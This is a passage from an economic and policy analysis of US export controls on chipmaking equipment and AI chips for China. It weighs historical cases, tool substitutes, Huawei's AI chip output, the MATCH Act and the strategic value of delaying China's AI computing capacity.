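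The South Korean government also encouraged fabs to stay with domestic suppliers. It subsidised local production after 2019, and a later government set a goal of raising the domestic share of materials and parts from 30 percent in 2022 to 50 percent by 2030. This policy is gentler than China's quota for equipment, but the hydrogen fluoride figures still don't show what fabs would have done without government encouragement.

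A fab has to qualify a new acid much as it qualifies a new machine, because trace metals in the acid can ruin wafers. But returning to the old supplier is much easier with acid than with machines. A fab with two approved acid suppliers can divide its orders differently every month and has no equipment to scrap, while a fab that has replaced an American etcher with a Chinese one owns a machine that may last another ten years. If South Korean fabs were slow to go back to Japanese acid, Chinese fabs will probably be slower to go back to American machines on existing lines.

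The South Korean case is much less useful for judging how easily a fab can leave its foreign suppliers in the first place. South Korean producers took over a large part of the hydrogen fluoride supply within a few years, but Chinese toolmakers have tried for much longer and still can't replace many foreign machines.

### Satellites without American parts

US controls on commercial satellites lasted much longer, and critics of the chip controls often cite them. In the 1990s two American satellite makers helped China investigate failed launches of Chinese rockets carrying their satellites. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's munitions list from March 1999. Exporters then needed an arms licence even for many small parts, and a European satellite containing one of those parts also came under American rules.

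Alcatel Space of France, later Thales Alenia Space, began to offer satellites that it described as "ITAR-free", a reference to the American International Traffic in Arms Regulations. They appealed to customers mainly because they could be launched on cheap Chinese rockets, which American rules barred from carrying anything with American parts. A Chinese operator launched one in 2007, and Indonesian and European operators followed. The European Space Agency also paid European companies to develop replacements for American components.

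The satellites were advertised as free of American parts but turned out to contain some. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American components maker, agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges that included unlicensed exports of parts for such satellites, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line. When YMTC examined its Chinese machines, it likewise found foreign parts inside them.

How many customers American companies lost is disputed. The Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023), which Reinsch co-wrote, says that the US share of the world satellite market shrank from 75 to 25 percent "in a few years", but gives no source. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group, used almost the same numbers for 1995 to 2005. If those dates are right, some of the fall may have come before the controls. Reinsch is well informed but not neutral,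 because he ran export controls at the Commerce Department when Congress removed satellites from its jurisdiction.

Other changes in the market could explain much of the decline. The telecommunications bust of the early 2000s cut demand for satellites, while European makers merged and became more competitive. Operators worldwide ordered only about twenty large communications satellites in a typical year, so one lost order could lower a country's share by five percentage points. The measured decline also depends on whether a count uses orders or revenue and whether it includes satellites built for the US government, a market mostly closed to foreign companies.

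Congress allowed the government to ease export controls on satellites in 2013, and most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. Exports to China stayed banned. Foreign operators bought satellites from the United States after the reform, but many had never stopped. Space Systems/Loral, a California company, was among the leading sellers of large commercial satellites for several years before the reform. Soon after it, orders for large satellites fell, and SpaceX began building thousands of small ones for its own Starlink network. The United States now makes most of the world's satellites, but mainly for an American operator, so its current share is almost useless for judging whether foreign customers came back.

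The satellite case supports the toolmakers' first claim, since controls gave foreign companies a reason to develop and buy products without American parts. It supports the claim about permanent loss much less, because satellite operators choose a builder for each new order, and American builders could win orders even while the controls applied.

### Nvidia's return to China

Nvidia's is the only case here in which Washington restored Chinese buyers' access to an American product. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI processors, created the H20, a weakened processor, to comply with US limits on sales to China. In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter.

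Washington agreed in July 2025 to grant licences for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but sales hardly recovered. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025, and blamed both geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Chinese processors were also approaching the H20's performance. It isn't possible to tell from sales figures alone how many customers would have returned without the official pressure.

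The H200 provides a clearer answer because it is a much better chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Chinese alternatives have yet to match its capabilities. President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, but Chinese companies also needed approval from their own government. The numbers at each stage show who was holding sales back.

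| Stage | Number of H200 chips |
|---|---|
| US licences | Up to 100,000 for each of ten companies |
| Chinese companies' requests | More than 400,000 |
| Approvals the Chinese government was considering in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Known deliveries by November 2026 | About 10,000 each to several companies |

The figure for requests is inferred from *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026), which reported that 200,000 chips would be less than half of what the companies had asked for. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US allowance has to stay outside mainland China. The companies may therefore still be able to use Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad.

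The Chinese government held back because officials worried that a flood of American processors would hinder the domestic chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). They also cited cybersecurity. Companies had to say how many chips they needed and why. Officials were willing to allow some H200s for training AI models, but wanted companies to give Chinese processors priority for running them. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the government wanted to ease a shortage temporarily and was still pursuing self-sufficiency.

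ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still wanted Nvidia's chips after Washington had cut them off more than once. By the end of October 2026, the three companies had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complied with US rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Sellers in mainland China were by then asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

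High prices partly reflect a shortage of computing power, since a company that can't get enough Chinese processors will pay a lot for any good alternative. They don't show that the same companies would choose Nvidia if both kinds were plentiful. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources say are waiting in Hong Kong are even weaker evidence of a preference for Nvidia. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, and 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion even at $20,000 each, so most of them can't be in that figure. Reuters does not say who paid for them, and Nvidia or its distributors may have sent some there in the hope of finding buyers.

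In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia could easily afford the halt, since the $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the data centre revenue it reported for the quarter. For Chinese buyers, it was another interruption in the supply of American chips, this time with the licences still in place.

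AI processors are easier to go back to than chipmaking machines. A data centre can run two brands side by side and replaces its chips every few years. Moving to a Chinese processor requires rewriting software, but a company that has kept its old Nvidia code can return without much trouble. The H200 case therefore shows that customers who distrust American supply can still choose a much better American product, but not that a fab would pay to requalify an American machine that was only slightly better.

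### French cotton after the blockade

The cases so far involve returns within a few years at most. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) tracks the effects of a much older interruption over decades. During the Napoleonic Wars, which ended in 1815, France tried to keep out goods from Britain, then far ahead in spinning cotton by machine. Smugglers still brought British goods into the French Empire, but the fighting changed their routes, which made it much harder to get goods into northern regions and only somewhat harder to get them into southern ones.

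Juhász used this difference as a natural experiment, estimating how much the longer routes protected each region from British competition. Regions that gained more protection built more mechanised spinning capacity. This gap in capacity lasted after the war, and firms in places with more post-war capacity were more productive thirty years later. French exports of cotton goods also grew, which suggests the industry had become more competitive. The regions with more spinning capacity had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not after that.

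This is good evidence for the toolmakers' third claim, that a protected producer can improve through use. It is weaker evidence that customers stay away, because France kept its ban on most British cotton goods after the war, so French weavers were not free to go back to British yarn. The ban applied to the whole country, so it can't easily explain why the north did better than the south, but it may explain why the French industry as a whole survived.

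Spinning machines were also easier to copy than etchers are. Britain banned exports of textile machinery for most of this period, yet French manufacturers obtained machines and hired British mechanics. An etcher depends on a much longer supply chain of specialised parts, many of which the controls also restrict.

### Four conditions for a lasting loss

The cases differ on four conditions that, under the threshold model, would make a customer more likely to stay away: the substitute has become good, the product rarely needs requalifying, a new cut-off still seems likely, and the state discourages a return.

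| Case | Quality of the substitute | Chances to choose again | Fear of another cut-off | State pressure against returning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Good enough for leading fabs | Frequent once both suppliers are approved | Lower after 2023 | Mild | Partial return in the first year |
| EUV photoresist | Comparable, partly from the same Japanese company | Some with each chip generation | Lower after 2023 | Mild | Buyers mostly stayed with Japanese companies |
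| Satellites | Good, from Europe | Every order | Low, except for launches from China | Some, from European space funding | Buyers kept ordering American satellites |
| Nvidia H200 | Clearly worse | Every few years | High | Strong | Buyers wanted to return, but their government limited imports |
| French cotton | Improved greatly | Constant | Low after the war | Very strong, through an import ban | Production persisted, but buyers had no free choice |

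Buyers in these cases never refused a clearly better product out of distrust when they were free to buy it. The strongest example of customers staying away is hydrogen fluoride, for which South Korean fabs had found a substitute that worked well. These cases count against the strong form of the toolmakers' fourth claim, that customers who have once feared a cut-off never come back. They are consistent with a weaker form, that customers don't come back if the substitute is about as good by the time the controls end.

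Nearly all Chinese fabs meet two of the conditions for a lasting loss of customers. They still have reason to fear another cut-off, and China's 50 percent rule discourages them from returning to foreign toolmakers.

The other two conditions depend on the machine and the production line. Chinese cleaning and polishing machines are already good enough for many mature lines, where new recipes are rare, so American and Japanese companies should expect to lose much of that business for good. Chinese fabs would probably buy more of KLA's inspection machines as soon as the law allowed, as Chinese internet companies tried to do with the H200. Etching and deposition fall in between, because each new chip generation gives Lam Research a chance to win orders but also gives AMEC and Naura more wafers to learn from.

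Some chipmakers may also change their products so they no longer need the restricted machine. CSIS calls this "designing around" American technology, as distinct from designing it out. Its example is packaging that combines several less advanced chips to do the work of a more advanced one. A fab that has replaced an American etcher with a Chinese one still needs an etcher and could switch back, but a fab that has built its products around a different method might have no use for the American machine at any price.

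Lifting the controls would directly affect only Chinese fabs' fear of being cut off. If a fab then wanted to buy 80 percent of a new line's equipment abroad, the 50 percent rule would still limit it to half, and only Beijing could raise that limit. China's government might relax the rule as part of a lasting settlement. Its handling of the H200 suggests that it would do this mainly for machines that Chinese companies can't yet make well, and would tighten the rule again as those companies improve.

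## What qualified substitutes mean for leverage over AI chips

The toolmakers' fifth claim is that the United States loses leverage along with sales, because it cannot threaten to withhold a machine that the customer no longer needs. This is almost self-evident for any single machine. But a fab needs every type of machine on its line, so a government can limit the fab's output by controlling just one type that the fab can't replace.

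### The machine that sets the limit

A line can process only as many wafers as its scarcest type of machine allows:

output = the smallest of (lithography capacity, etching capacity, deposition capacity, inspection capacity, and so on)

Suppose a fab has enough Dutch scanners for 20,000 wafers a month, inspection machines for 25,000, deposition machines for 30,000, and etchers for 30,000 (half American, half Chinese). These numbers are invented. The fab can produce only 20,000 wafers a month because its scanners can't process more. Buying enough Chinese etchers to double their capacity wouldn't raise that limit, but it would change how much output the fab loses if a supplier's machines stop working.

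| Situation | Output before the purchase | Output after it |
|---|---|---|
| All machines running | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| American etchers stop | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Dutch scanners stop | 0 | 0 |

Washington could once threaten to cut the fab's output by a quarter by stopping its American etchers. That threat now has no force, as the toolmakers say. The threat to stop the scanners is as strong as before, but Washington can use it only with Dutch help or through American rules that apply to ASML.

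Scanners are especially scarce in a fab that makes advanced chips without EUV machines, because it prints the finest layers in several passes. If a chip normally takes 40 exposures and ten of them must each be replaced by four, the total rises to 70, and scanners that could handle 20,000 wafers a month can handle only about 11,400. The extra passes also add etching and deposition steps, which create more chances to ruin a chip.

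### Small losses on large chips

A fab that replaced every machine with a slightly worse substitute could end up with far fewer good chips. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds on 99.95 percent of chips, about 61 percent of the chips survive (0.9995 to the 1,000th power). At 99.9 percent per step, about 37 percent do. If only 100 of the steps had the lower rate, 58 percent would survive. If 500 did, 47 percent would survive, which is more than a fifth fewer good chips from the same number of wafers than with the higher rate at every step. Fabs can therefore use a few slightly worse machines with little loss, but the loss grows as they replace more.

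Defects tend to ruin a larger share of AI processors than of most other chips, because AI processors are large and a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives an example in the full report behind Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026). If 70 percent of phone chips of 137 square millimetres work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same density of defects.

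Huawei's current AI processor, the Ascend 950, has two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each. By the same formula, and at the same density of defects, 35 percent of these pieces would work. If a substitute machine lowered the yield of phone chips from 70 to 65 percent, the yield of the larger pieces would fall to 28 percent. The phone-chip line would lose 7 percent of its output and the AI line about 20 percent. A Chinese etcher that qualifies for phone chips at 7 nm may therefore still be a poor choice for AI chips at the same node. Huawei's previous processor used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres, and Epoch thinks the company probably chose smaller ones for the Ascend 950 to limit this kind of loss.

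### Which machines have substitutes

| Product | Chinese substitute for making AI chips | Leading foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | None in volume production | ASML, Nikon |
| Inspection and measurement machines | Few | KLA |
| Etchers | Good enough for some steps | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Deposition machines | Good enough for some films, weak in atomic layer deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
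| High-bandwidth memory | In production, but scarce and about two generations behind | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |

Lithography is the clearest case, because Chinese companies have almost no share of the market. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese machines more advanced than DUV until after 2030, which would hold SMIC to roughly 5 nm until then. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) quotes a TrendForce analyst who calls lithography the most significant bottleneck. The article also reports that SMIC's yields are worsening as it moves to four passes per layer.

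The Chinese immersion scanners now going to fabs for testing could ease the shortage of DUV capacity, but slowly. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 advanced foreign DUV machines are running in Chinese fabs. The roughly twenty Chinese scanners planned for 2027 would add less than 7 percent to that, even if all qualified and worked as fast as ASML's.

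*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, is more optimistic about Chinese etching and deposition machines. It judges them to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though perhaps slower than foreign machines and too few to replace Tokyo Electron's quickly. This is plausible for etching, given AMEC's sales to TSMC, though Naura's etchers were only on trial at SMIC's 7 nm line in late 2025. It is too generous for deposition, because Chinese companies have barely entered atomic layer deposition, which advanced chips depend on.

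American companies' strongest remaining position is in inspection equipment. YMTC, which has replaced more foreign equipment than most Chinese fabs, still buys its inspection systems abroad. A fab without good inspection machines can keep processing wafers, but its engineers will be slower to find which step is ruining them. They would also struggle to judge a new Chinese etcher, so a shortage of inspection machines could slow the approval of substitutes for other foreign tools.

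To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component used with AI chips, a memory company etches deep holes through thin DRAM wafers, fills them with copper, and stacks and connects the pieces. According to Epoch's list of stacking equipment, export controls cover the machines that fill the holes and Lam's machines for etching them, but not Tokyo Electron's etching machines or most bonding, cutting and alignment equipment. So the controls on stacking equipment apply to etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers have made some of their largest gains. If the toolmakers are right about lost leverage anywhere in the AI supply chain, they are most likely right about memory.

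### Foreign parts and foreign engineers

Chinese machines still contain foreign parts, as YMTC found, and Washington could withhold those instead. Representative Michael Baumgartner's proposed amendment to the House defense bill (Baumgartner 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) lists the parts that worry lawmakers: electrostatic chucks, light sources for DUV machines, optics, lasers, and the generators and matching networks that supply etchers with radio-frequency power. It also declares that toolmakers in adversary countries should not benefit from any American or allied components.

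Withholding such parts could hurt Naura and AMEC, and through them every fab they supply. But a toolmaker that finds a Chinese power generator can build it into all its machines, spreading the cost of switching over many customers, although cautious fabs will want to retest the altered machines. Naura already makes electrostatic chucks, which it developed to repair YMTC's Lam machines. If foreign chucks were banned now, at least one Chinese company could already do without them.

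Service raises a similar problem for machines already installed. American companies are barred from servicing advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, and they keep full-time staff there to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect these machines to stop working within a year if the companies leave. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers are Chinese, many work for subcontractors, and the fabs could hire them.

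YMTC's record supports the doubters, at least for etching and deposition. Its first two factories were nearly full in early 2026, more than three years after American companies stopped servicing their machines there. Dutch and Japanese companies could still help with their own machines, though.

Scanners would be harder to keep running. Their light comes from excimer lasers, which wear out. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese source and says that unauthorised sellers of spare parts are common in the industry. A service ban would probably still reduce capacity only gradually. If a fab lost a tenth of its working scanners each year because it couldn't repair them, it would still have 73 percent of them after three years, and it could strip the broken ones for parts.

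### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, so its output is a good measure of what the controls have achieved. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's processors are also much more powerful. Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a processor from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds its supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

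Memory explains much of the shortfall. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million processors will use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in later, and 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei would produce around 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM.

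Epoch splits this gap into how much usable HBM each company can get and how much computing power each delivers per gigabyte of that memory. Multiplying Nvidia's two advantages gives its total lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9.1 times |
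| Combined | About 200 times | About 100 times |

In the forecast, memory is no longer the overwhelming problem by 2028, because CXMT is assumed to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 three years later. Scarce memory would then account for only slightly more of the gap than weaker processors. The processors are weaker partly because TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC can without EUV. The bottleneck would therefore start to move from memory, which depends heavily on etching and deposition, towards processors, which depend on lithography.

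The forecast for memory could easily be wrong. CXMT has been free to buy some American machines, and if it lost that access, it would need Chinese machines good enough to reach the forecast volumes. Huawei could also smuggle in more foreign memory. Epoch calculates that smuggling ten times Huawei's expected domestic supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and still leave Huawei's output at about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

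Satellite images offer a partial check on these estimates. In another Epoch study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They inferred its electrical capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which processors were inside. They concluded in November 2026 that the three operating AI buildings held the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

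Horinger is better evidence of how much computing power China has than of what its fabs can make. Nearly all its processors are Ascend 910Cs. A teardown of this model found South Korean memory and logic made by TSMC, which Huawei obtained through a shell company. The site would look much the same today if Chinese fabs had never approved a domestic etcher. The Ascend 950, for which Huawei relies far more on SMIC, will be a better test of what Chinese fabs can make.

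### The order on Hua Hong

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department sent letters ordering Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and other toolmakers to stop shipping certain machines to Hua Hong and its subsidiary Huali, investingLive wrote, citing Reuters. Huali was preparing to move beyond mature nodes and make 7 nm chips in Shanghai, which only SMIC had done in China. Suppliers warned that they could lose billions of dollars in sales, particularly if Hua Hong bought European or Japanese machines instead for the fabs it was building.

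The order came when the customer could switch suppliers most easily, because a fab under construction has to qualify machines anyway. It also gave every other mature-node fab reason to fear that it could lose American suppliers if it planned to move to more advanced chips. Toolmakers have been describing this kind of fear since 2020.

The order did not close the wider mature market, since four months later Applied Materials was forecasting higher Chinese revenue from 28 nm lines. A warning about lost sales does not show that the order failed in its aim. If Huali starts 7 nm production on time with Japanese and Chinese machines, Washington had little leverage left over this customer. A long delay, or poor yields because Huali can't get KLA's inspection machines, would suggest that Washington still had some.

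### The MATCH Act

Lawmakers from both parties want to stop third-country suppliers from filling such gaps. Their bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April 2026, according to The Next Web. It would ban sales of "chokepoint" machines to anywhere in China. The original bill named immersion scanners and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures, but an amendment dropped the blanket ban on the etchers, Tom's Hardware reported. The bill would also restrict sales and service to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips and to named companies, including SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

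The U.S. House of Representatives' March text of the *MATCH Act* (2026) gave the administration 150 days to introduce the American controls and gave allies the same time to match them. If allies did not, Washington would extend its own rules to their machines. The Senate's version, published by the U.S. Congress, has the same deadline but puts more weight on persuasion, describing a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the most sustainable way to align the controls.

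Baumgartner's amendment of June 2026 changed several terms:

- Allies would get 240 days, and the administration could extend this once by up to 60.
- Servicing any covered item at an important advanced fab would require a licence.
- Any controlled American content, however small, would bring a foreign machine under American rules.
- Existing fabs in China that belong to foreign companies, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt from the countrywide bans.
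- The law would expire after five years.

A longer deadline makes agreement with allies easier but gives fabs more time to stockpile. According to IO+, Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, or roughly $6 billion a year. At that rate, 90 extra days would let them buy another $1.5 billion. They would probably buy faster if they knew a ban was coming.

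Supporters argue that controls on individual fabs are easy to evade because companies can buy machines for an older fab and later move them to an advanced one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains. They also want American companies to compete on equal terms. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, adds that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, ASML would lose its Chinese customers with or without a ban, and a ban would only take away the sales it could make before then.

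The Dutch government objects that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls. On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed its opposition at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, and that European controls do not leak. Dutch rules allowed ASML's large sales to restricted Chinese companies, so those sales are consistent with his claim about leaks, and the disagreement is over what the rules should forbid.

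JPMorgan estimated that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). China provides about 20 percent of ASML's sales, so the loss would equal roughly half of its business there. IO+ gives a worst case of $9 billion in lost sales. Zeiss, the German maker of ASML's optics, warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately.

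American toolmakers have mixed interests in the bill. Their trade associations have long asked for allied rules to match American ones, and the bill would make them match. But it could also end sales that are still legal, such as those to CXMT or to the named companies' older fabs.

China may also punish companies for complying with American export controls. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML could then have to choose between breaking American rules and breaking Chinese ones.

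The bill was close to passage in early December but had not become law, so the deadline for allies could still change. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) named it as one of three export control bills that senators planned to fold into the annual defense bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for that package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that three bills, presumably the three Chow listed, had needed only Scott's approval, and that leaders would release the text within days. On 5 December, 葉 wrote that lawmakers were still working to attach the MATCH Act, with a final vote due before the holiday recess.

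### What each policy assumes

The toolmakers' claims matter differently for each of the policies that Washington might choose.

| Policy | What has to be true for it to work | Where that is most likely | Where it is least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep selling to preserve dependence | Sales delay the approval of substitutes, and Washington will one day use the dependence | Inspection machines | Cleaning machines |
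| Ban American sales alone | No third-country company sells a good alternative | Inspection machines | Etchers and deposition machines |
| Ban sales together with allies | Allies enforce the ban, and Chinese machines are far behind | Scanners | Etchers for mature lines |
| Withhold parts and service | Chinese engineers and parts makers can't fill in | Scanner lasers and optics | Chucks and routine maintenance |

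Continued sales look best for machines that do not relieve a bottleneck. On a line that is short of scanners, an extra scanner adds AI chips immediately, while an extra etcher adds none and may take an order that would have given AMEC experience. This suggests restricting scanners tightly and etchers loosely, at least for logic chips. This approach is riskier for memory, since HBM is currently the tighter constraint and its makers need etching and deposition machines.

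China's 50 percent rule weakens the case for sales as well, because fabs have to buy many Chinese machines whatever Washington allows.

A unilateral U.S. ban on etchers works only if Tokyo Electron doesn't replace Lam, and Tokyo Electron's growth in China suggests that it often will. An allied ban would remove that alternative, but Chinese customers would then buy from a Chinese company if one could fill the order. No Chinese company can yet do so for scanners, so the toolmakers' warning about substitutes applies least to scanners, where the MATCH Act is strongest.

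An allied ban could still lead Chinese engineers to learn how ASML's scanners work. Critics quoted by IO+ argue that fabs cut off from ASML would take apart and copy the scanners they have. Copying the hardest parts, such as the optics, would probably take years, but fabs that can still order from ASML have much less reason to let anyone dismantle a working scanner.

Withholding parts and service is the quickest way to reduce existing output, but also the hardest to repeat. Once fabs have found their own engineers, lasers and spare parts, a second threat would be much weaker. As in the threshold example of a fab choosing a substitute, a fab that has paid for a way to operate without ASML's help would keep it ready.

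### From Washington to The Hague and Tokyo

American leverage is likely to weaken before allied leverage does. A chipmaker worried about American controls will usually replace American machines first. It may buy Japanese etchers until Chinese ones are good enough, but it can buy immersion scanners only from ASML and Nikon. In the earlier example, the United States loses its leverage over etchers, but a threat to cut off Dutch scanners still puts the whole production line at risk.

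Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of logic on top of each other, because SMIC can't shrink transistors much further. It expects to do this in its AI chips from 2030. Many of the machines it needs come from companies such as Besi of the Netherlands, EV Group of Austria and DISCO of Japan, and export controls mostly don't cover these machines. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, though orders from other Chinese chipmakers could explain part of that rise. European and Japanese governments will have more say than Washington over whether Huawei can buy these machines, unless Washington extends its rules to the companies that make them.

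The foreign direct product rule lets the United States use its allies' leverage, because foreign machines contain American technology. The zero-content threshold in Baumgartner's amendment would make the rule very broad. It also covers foreign machines containing chips designed or made with American technology, and almost any modern machine contains such chips. A Japanese company that removed the American components from its machines might still fall under the rule.

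Washington might not be able to enforce such a rule against a determined ally. According to ChinaTalk, in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. The Dutch and Japanese have already accepted some American controls on chipmaking machines, so enforcement may be easier than the 1982 case suggests. But a threat that depends on another government's cooperation is weaker than one Washington can carry out alone, and allied toolmakers would have a strong reason to reduce their dependence on American parts.

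China's own machines could end allied leverage too. That probably won't happen until after 2030 for scanners, but it may already have happened for etchers on mature lines.

### When a delay is worth most

If substitutes are coming anyway, controls can only gain time, and the value of that time depends on what happens during it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI rather than chips, because the most advanced AI systems need enormous computing power. On that view, the United States should care less about which country makes more etching tools in 2040 than about which has more computing power when AI becomes most consequential.

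Whether a broad ban helps the United States depends on which years matter most for AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban reduces China's output of AI chips by the equivalent of 400,000 H100s a year from 2027 through 2029. It also speeds up Chinese toolmakers, so that from 2031 China produces 300,000 more a year than it would have without the ban. China's cumulative production would catch up at the end of 2034 and be higher afterwards. Its usable stock would recover sooner, because old chips lose their value quickly. The ban would help the United States if the crucial years fall before 2030, but hurt it if they fall in the late 2030s.

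In this example, how much computing power China later gains from the ban depends entirely on how much the ban speeds up Chinese toolmakers. If their machines would have arrived at the same time anyway, the ban still causes the delay but doesn't add the extra 300,000 a year.

Delays may also become more valuable as Chinese production grows. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Epoch estimates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, compared with 880,000 in 2026. Delaying that growth by a year near the end of the decade would deny China far more computing power than a one-year delay now. That is a reason to save some leverage for later, but only if it will last, which is probably true of leverage over scanners but may not be true of leverage over etchers.

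Selling chips can undo the effect of withholding the machines that make them. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Sales on that scale would give China, within a year, the computing power that a ban on scanners was meant to delay by several years. Actual deliveries have been far smaller, largely because Beijing limited them.
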